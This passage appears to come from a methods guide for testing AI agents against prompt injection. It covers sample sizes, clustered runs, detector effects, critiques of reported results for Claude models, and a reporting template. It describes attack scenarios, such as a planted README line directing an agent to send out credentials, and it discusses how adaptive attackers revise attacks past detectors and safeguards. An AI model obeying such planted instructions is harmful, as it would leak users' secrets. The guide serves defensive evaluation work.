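Real false alarms tend to recur on the same kinds of output, so the team should count the lost tasks directly.

The folder name matters here too, because a directory listing is itself tool output. If the listing contains "injection-tests", a detector that has learned the word "injection" might block it before the agent opens the README. The attack would then fail because of the folder name, but it would count as a success for the defence. None of these studies varied folder names, but running the detector on the listing under both names takes minutes.

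A model trained to resist injection has no threshold to set, so the team can instead give it two harmless requests, in both orders, and count how often it doesn't carry out the second.

### From the detector to the agent

All these steps measure which texts a detector blocks. The ASR of the whole system also depends on whether the agent would obey the attacks the detector misses. Suppose an agent without a detector obeys 10 of 100 injections, and a detector catches 80 of the same 100. The ASR stays at 10% if the detector misses all ten that the agent obeys, and falls to zero if it catches all ten. If detection is unrelated to whether the agent obeys, the ASR will be about 2%.

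Biswas's results are closest to the last case. On a small Qwen model, the injections that ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded 38% of the time and those it caught would have succeeded 46% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The detector missed 64% of the injections that worked. But the model was only summarising documents and had no tools, so an agent might show a different pattern. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an adaptive attacker would probably get more attacks past the detector.

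A detector test also does not show what the agent does after a block. If the detector withholds the README, the agent might finish the bug fix without it, read the file again in smaller pieces that pass the detector, or give up. The harness may insert a notice that it removed a suspected injection, a new cue that could make the agent more cautious for the rest of the run. Measuring these effects requires running the whole agent with and without attacks, each with the defence on and off.

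## Setting the number of runs and wording the claim

Suppose a tester runs the date-parser attack 20 times under each of two folder names and counts 7 successes under one name and 10 under the other. With so few runs, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as this one, 15 percentage points. The tester needs to decide before starting how many runs to make, and then claim only what those runs can support.

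### How many runs a comparison needs

The renaming test on ASB gives realistic figures to plan with. Neutral tool names raised GPT-5-mini's ASR from 36.67% to 48.34%, counting only runs without a refusal. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the runs are independent, each arm needs

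n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

runs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two ASRs. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error rate, for a test that looks for a change in either direction, and the 0.84 to the 80% power. Here the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.232 + 0.250) ÷ 0.1167² ≈ 278,

or about 280 runs per arm. Smaller differences need far more.

| Rise in ASR to detect | Independent runs per arm |
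|---|---|
| 36.67% to 56.67% | 94 |
| 36.67% to 48.34% | 280 |
| 36.67% to 41.67% | 1,490 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 4,670 |

The last two rows matter most for strong agents. An increase in ASR from 0.5% to 1% is serious for a company whose agent reads thousands of web pages, but a test of ordinary size would miss it.

With 100 runs per arm, a tester would detect the rise from 36.67% to 48.34% only about 39% of the time. The observed rise would have to reach about 14 points to count as significant, so any significant rise would overstate the true one of 11.67 points.

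The formula requires both ASRs, which the tester doesn't know in advance. A few trial runs can provide an estimate of the first. For the second, it is better to add the smallest rise that would change a decision than to add a published effect, which may be too large. The interval for the ASB result runs from 4.44 to 19.07 points, and detecting a rise of 4.44 points would take about 1,900 runs per arm.

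It is harder to show that a name makes no difference. The confidence interval around the measured difference has to be narrow enough to exclude any effect that would matter. A non-significant result isn't enough, because a small test misses most differences. At an ASR of about 37%, an interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points takes roughly 710 independent runs per arm.

Testing several names at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. On MCPTox, Karamchandani and colleagues used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons and the others by progressively less. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison between threatening names and matched neutral ones had a p-value of 0.014, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Correcting for five comparisons raised it to 0.068.

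A claim that one model is more sensitive to names than another needs a direct comparison of the two effects. ASB's neutral names had a slightly larger effect on Haiku than on GPT-5-mini, but the interval for the difference between the effects ran from −12.45 to +8.44 points, so the data can't show which model is more sensitive.

### Runs that share a tool or a text

The figure of 280 assumes independent runs. ASB's runs weren't independent because many shared an attack tool, and runs that share a wording of the planted line aren't independent either. If an agent obeys a particular sentence once, it will probably obey it again, so 28 runs with that sentence provide less information than one run with each of 28 sentences.

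A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that *N* grouped runs are worth is

*N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ],

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike the runs in a group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). Suppose a tester makes 280 runs with ten wordings of the planted line, 28 runs each, and ρ is 0.1. Then the 280 runs are worth

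280 ÷ (1 + 27 × 0.1) ≈ 76

independent ones. More reruns of the same ten wordings would help very little. Even with a million of them, the total could never be worth more than 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 independent runs. The tester has to write more wordings, with different techniques behind them.

Pairing, or using the same wordings in both arms, recovers some of the lost information because each wording can be compared with itself. One wording might succeed 10% of the time under the original folder name and 20% under the neutral one, while another succeeds 70% and 80% of the time. The neutral name raises both rates by 10 points, and the 60-point gap between the wordings doesn't affect the paired comparison. Variation in the name's effect from one wording to the next still limits the comparison's precision.

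Testers can pair runs only if they can tell which ones match. ASB's result files contain no task identifiers and list runs in the order they finished, so Karamchandani and colleagues couldn't match individual tasks. They combined the outcomes of the five tasks for each tool and repetition and paired those totals. Saving an identifier for the task, the attack text and the name with every run avoids this problem.

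The interval should also reflect the grouping. The method that Karamchandani and colleagues used to resample whole tools, a cluster bootstrap, works like this for ASB:

1. Draw 36 tools at random from the 36, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every run of each drawn tool, in both arms, and calculate the difference in ASR.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the differences is the usual choice of interval.

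If a few tools produced most of the effect, the result would change a lot depending on whether the draw included them, so the interval would be wide. The method tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a handful of groups, so it doesn't make up for having only three attack texts.

Grouping widened the published interval on ASB. If the 540 runs in each arm had been independent, the interval for GPT-5-mini would have run from about 5.8 to 17.5 points. Even with pairing, the actual interval is as wide as about 350 independent runs per arm would give.

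Failed runs can undermine a test even when the number of runs was carefully planned. When Karamchandani and colleagues made ASB's tasks more concrete as a diagnostic, 22.4% of Haiku's runs produced no usable plan. Dropping that many runs from one arm could create or hide a difference between arms. If the conclusion depends on whether the failures count as successful attacks, the test is inconclusive.

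### What zero successes show

An attack that never succeeds in 129 trials may still have a success rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%.

If the true rate were higher than 2.3%, 129 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit and is easy to do mentally.

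| Independent trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the ASR |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided, which suits a tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for 0 in 129 would be about 2.8%.

The limit applies only to trials of the kind sampled. If all 129 trials used one sentence in one README, the calculation bounds the success rate of that sentence in that README. It does not bound the success rate of a new sentence written by a determined attacker, however many more runs use the old one. Only trials in which the agent read the planted line count, so if it did so in 60 of them, the upper limit is 4.9%.

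### Small rates over many attempts

If each attempt independently had a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would have a 3.0% chance of at least one success after 15 attempts and a 63% chance after 500.

Real attempts don't accumulate so predictably. Suppose 5% of first attempts succeed across 100 scenarios. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, making 100 attempts in each scenario will break about 99 of them. But if attempts always succeed in five scenarios and never in the other 95, the first attempt breaks five and the next 99 attempts break no more.

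Measured results fall in between. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attempt against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark by Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Success rates also depend on the surface being attacked. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases by the 200th. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

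So a tester can't work out the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and has to measure it.

### Testing a current claim

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an ASR of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms both figures and gives 0.2% for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The test conditions limit what these figures show.

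The Gray Swan figures come from 1,130 fixed attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks were selected from a competition because they worked across several models. Nobody revised them against Opus 5, so 2.0% isn't the success rate of an adaptive attacker. According to the card, fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

The browser result is for the model and auto mode together. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, and it combines probes that flag suspicious tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The agent ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's products, and the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt when the model used extended thinking.

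| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, Opus 5 is clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8. But with auto mode, attacks on Opus 4.8 already succeeded in only one scenario, and the difference between one and zero is well within chance. The headline result of zero is therefore due at least as much to auto mode as to the new model. Claude Cowork also always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off, and neither column shows results for that configuration.

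Anthropic followed good practice by choosing environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so every trial counts, and by having a program in each environment check whether the attack worked. But the scenarios are a curated set rather than a random sample of what attackers do on the web. If they were a random sample, the upper limit would be 2.3% of scenarios broken within ten attempts. Counting the 1,290 attempts as independent trials and reporting a limit of 0.23% would be wrong, because attempts on the same scenario are too alike.

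The card's other results show how alike the attempts are. This table compares the number of scenarios that attackers broke with the number they would have broken if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. All three rows are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken if independent | Scenarios actually broken |
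|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 200 | About 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 200 | About 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 10 | About 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The average of 0.54% is far below the rate in that scenario and above the rate of zero in the other 13. The rate per attempt and the number of broken scenarios can also move in opposite directions. Turning on the probes in the coding test lowered Mythos 5's rate per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. Neither change is large enough to mean much, but a developer who reported only one of them could make the probes look either helpful or harmful.

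The attackers also varied in how adaptive they were. In the coding test, Gray Swan's attack software had optimised its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic used them on Opus 5. A public bug bounty, in which people attack the latest model directly, was still in preparation when the card appeared. The browser results don't include how often the agent finished its ordinary task with auto mode on, so they don't show how much legitimate work was blocked to reach the zero result.

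In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports that a researcher later demonstrated a compromise of Claude Code with auto mode on, although people dispute whether the attack counts as prompt injection.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes the weaker claim that the model performed "similarly or better" on every prompt-injection evaluation the card reports. A reader of the launch post would expect improvement on every test, but the card's wording allows for some tests on which the model did not improve.

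### A ladder of claims

A test's controls limit how broad a claim about resistance it can support. The table starts with the narrowest claim and adds one condition at a time.

| Claim | Controls it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent did not obey the injection in these runs | A log showing that the text reached the agent, a scorer that also counts failed attempts to obey, and clean runs in which the agent does its work |
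| It did not obey under neutral labels either | The same attack under neutral names chosen in advance, with a fresh run of the original names for comparison |
| It did not obey at any of these entry points | The same text in each place that an outsider can write to, exposure counted separately for each, and more than one user request |
| It did not obey when adaptive attackers tried | People or software that revise their attacks against this agent with its defences on, and a record of how many attempts and techniques they used |

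A test can meet the last condition without meeting the ones in between. If skilled attackers spend a week on an agent in a folder called "injection-tests" and fail, the tester can report that they failed in that setting, but the folder's name may have made the agent warier. The claim should list the conditions the test met, rather than name only the last one and imply the rest.

Each condition also needs enough runs of its own. Three hundred independent runs without a successful attack give an upper limit of 1.0% on the attack success rate. If the tester divides those runs equally between three entry points, the limit for each one is 3.0%. The pooled 1.0% limit still applies to an even mixture of the three, but an attacker can choose to use only the weakest.

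The upper limit doesn't apply to the adaptive attacker, because fifty revisions of an attack on one scenario are a search in which each attempt depends on the last. The tester should say how long the attackers searched, what they knew about the system and whether they were still making progress when they stopped. "Two people made 50 attempts each over three days without success" is more informative than an ASR of 0%.

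A claim that one model is "more resistant" than another should name the test, because the ranking can differ between tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5, but in the browser test without safeguards, Mythos 5 was far less resistant than Sonnet 5. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, largely matches Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

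The Decoder's headline, that Opus 5 "may have solved browser-based prompt injection", can be rewritten to fit the evidence:

> In Anthropic's test of 129 selected browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Claude Cowork with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model used extended thinking and in 15 when it did not.

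This version is too long for a good headline, but it names the product, the safeguards and the number of attempts, and it shows how much of the result depends on the safeguards. It doesn't mention neutral labels because Anthropic doesn't report varying them.

### A reporting template

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) offer a general starting point for such reports, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They compiled it from their own experience of building benchmarks, a survey of good practice and previously reported faults. For example, τ-bench counted empty responses as successes, which is close to the problem of an agent that looks secure because it does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that such faults can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a security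 benchmark with a complicated scoring system, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%.

The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. The template below follows that order and adds what a prompt-injection test needs. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Entry | What to state | Date-parser example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Model version, harness, permissions, defences and date | Model and harness versions, network blocked, no detector, 5 October |
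| Task and threat | The user's request, the attacker's goal and who can write to the entry point | Fix the date parser; send out the credentials; any contributor can edit the README |
| Visible cues | Names and other text that suggest an attack or a test, and what the tester did about them | Folder "injection-tests" compared with "inventory-tests"; dummy key in a realistic format |
| Attacks | Number of techniques and texts, fixed or adaptive, attempts per text | 4 techniques, 40 fixed texts, 8 runs of each text per folder |
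| Clean runs | Ordinary tasks completed in each arm | 58 of 60 and 57 of 60 |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, including blocked attempts and refusals | Any call that tries to send the credentials, even if it fails |
| Scorer check | Errors found by reading a sample of runs | 1 error in 100 runs |
| Exposure | Runs in which the text reached the agent | 301 of 320 and 296 of 320 |
| Failed runs | Number in each arm and how the tester counted them | None |
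| Result | Successes and ASR in each arm, with the denominator | 12 of 301 (4.0%) and 21 of 296 (7.1%) |
| Comparison | Difference, interval and the unit used for grouping | +3.1 points (−1.0 to +7.2), resampling whole texts |
| Plan | Main comparison, when the tester chose it and how many others they tried | Chosen before the first run; no others |
| Claim | The narrowest wording that fits, and what the test left out | See below |

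The scorer's accuracy is worth reporting as a number even when the scorer is a program. Karamchandani and colleagues had to write their own scorer for MCPTox, and compared its verdicts with the benchmark's published labels. The scorer found 95.3% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others. On ASB, they detected refusals by keyword, then checked the result with the benchmark's own language-model judge, which changed the measured effect of the neutral names by at most 1.2 points. With these figures, a reader can see that scoring errors are too small to explain a rise of 11.67 points.

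The result line counts only runs in which the agent read the text, as an earlier Anthropic browser test did. The tester should also give the rates over all runs, which in the example are 12 of 320 (3.8%) and 21 of 320 (6.6%).

For the invented results, a suitable claim would be:

> The test used 40 fixed attack texts in a README. When the agent read the text, it tried to send the credentials in 4.0% of runs under the original folder name and 7.1% under the neutral one. The test was too small to show whether the name made a difference. It did not cover other entry points, other user requests or adaptive attackers.
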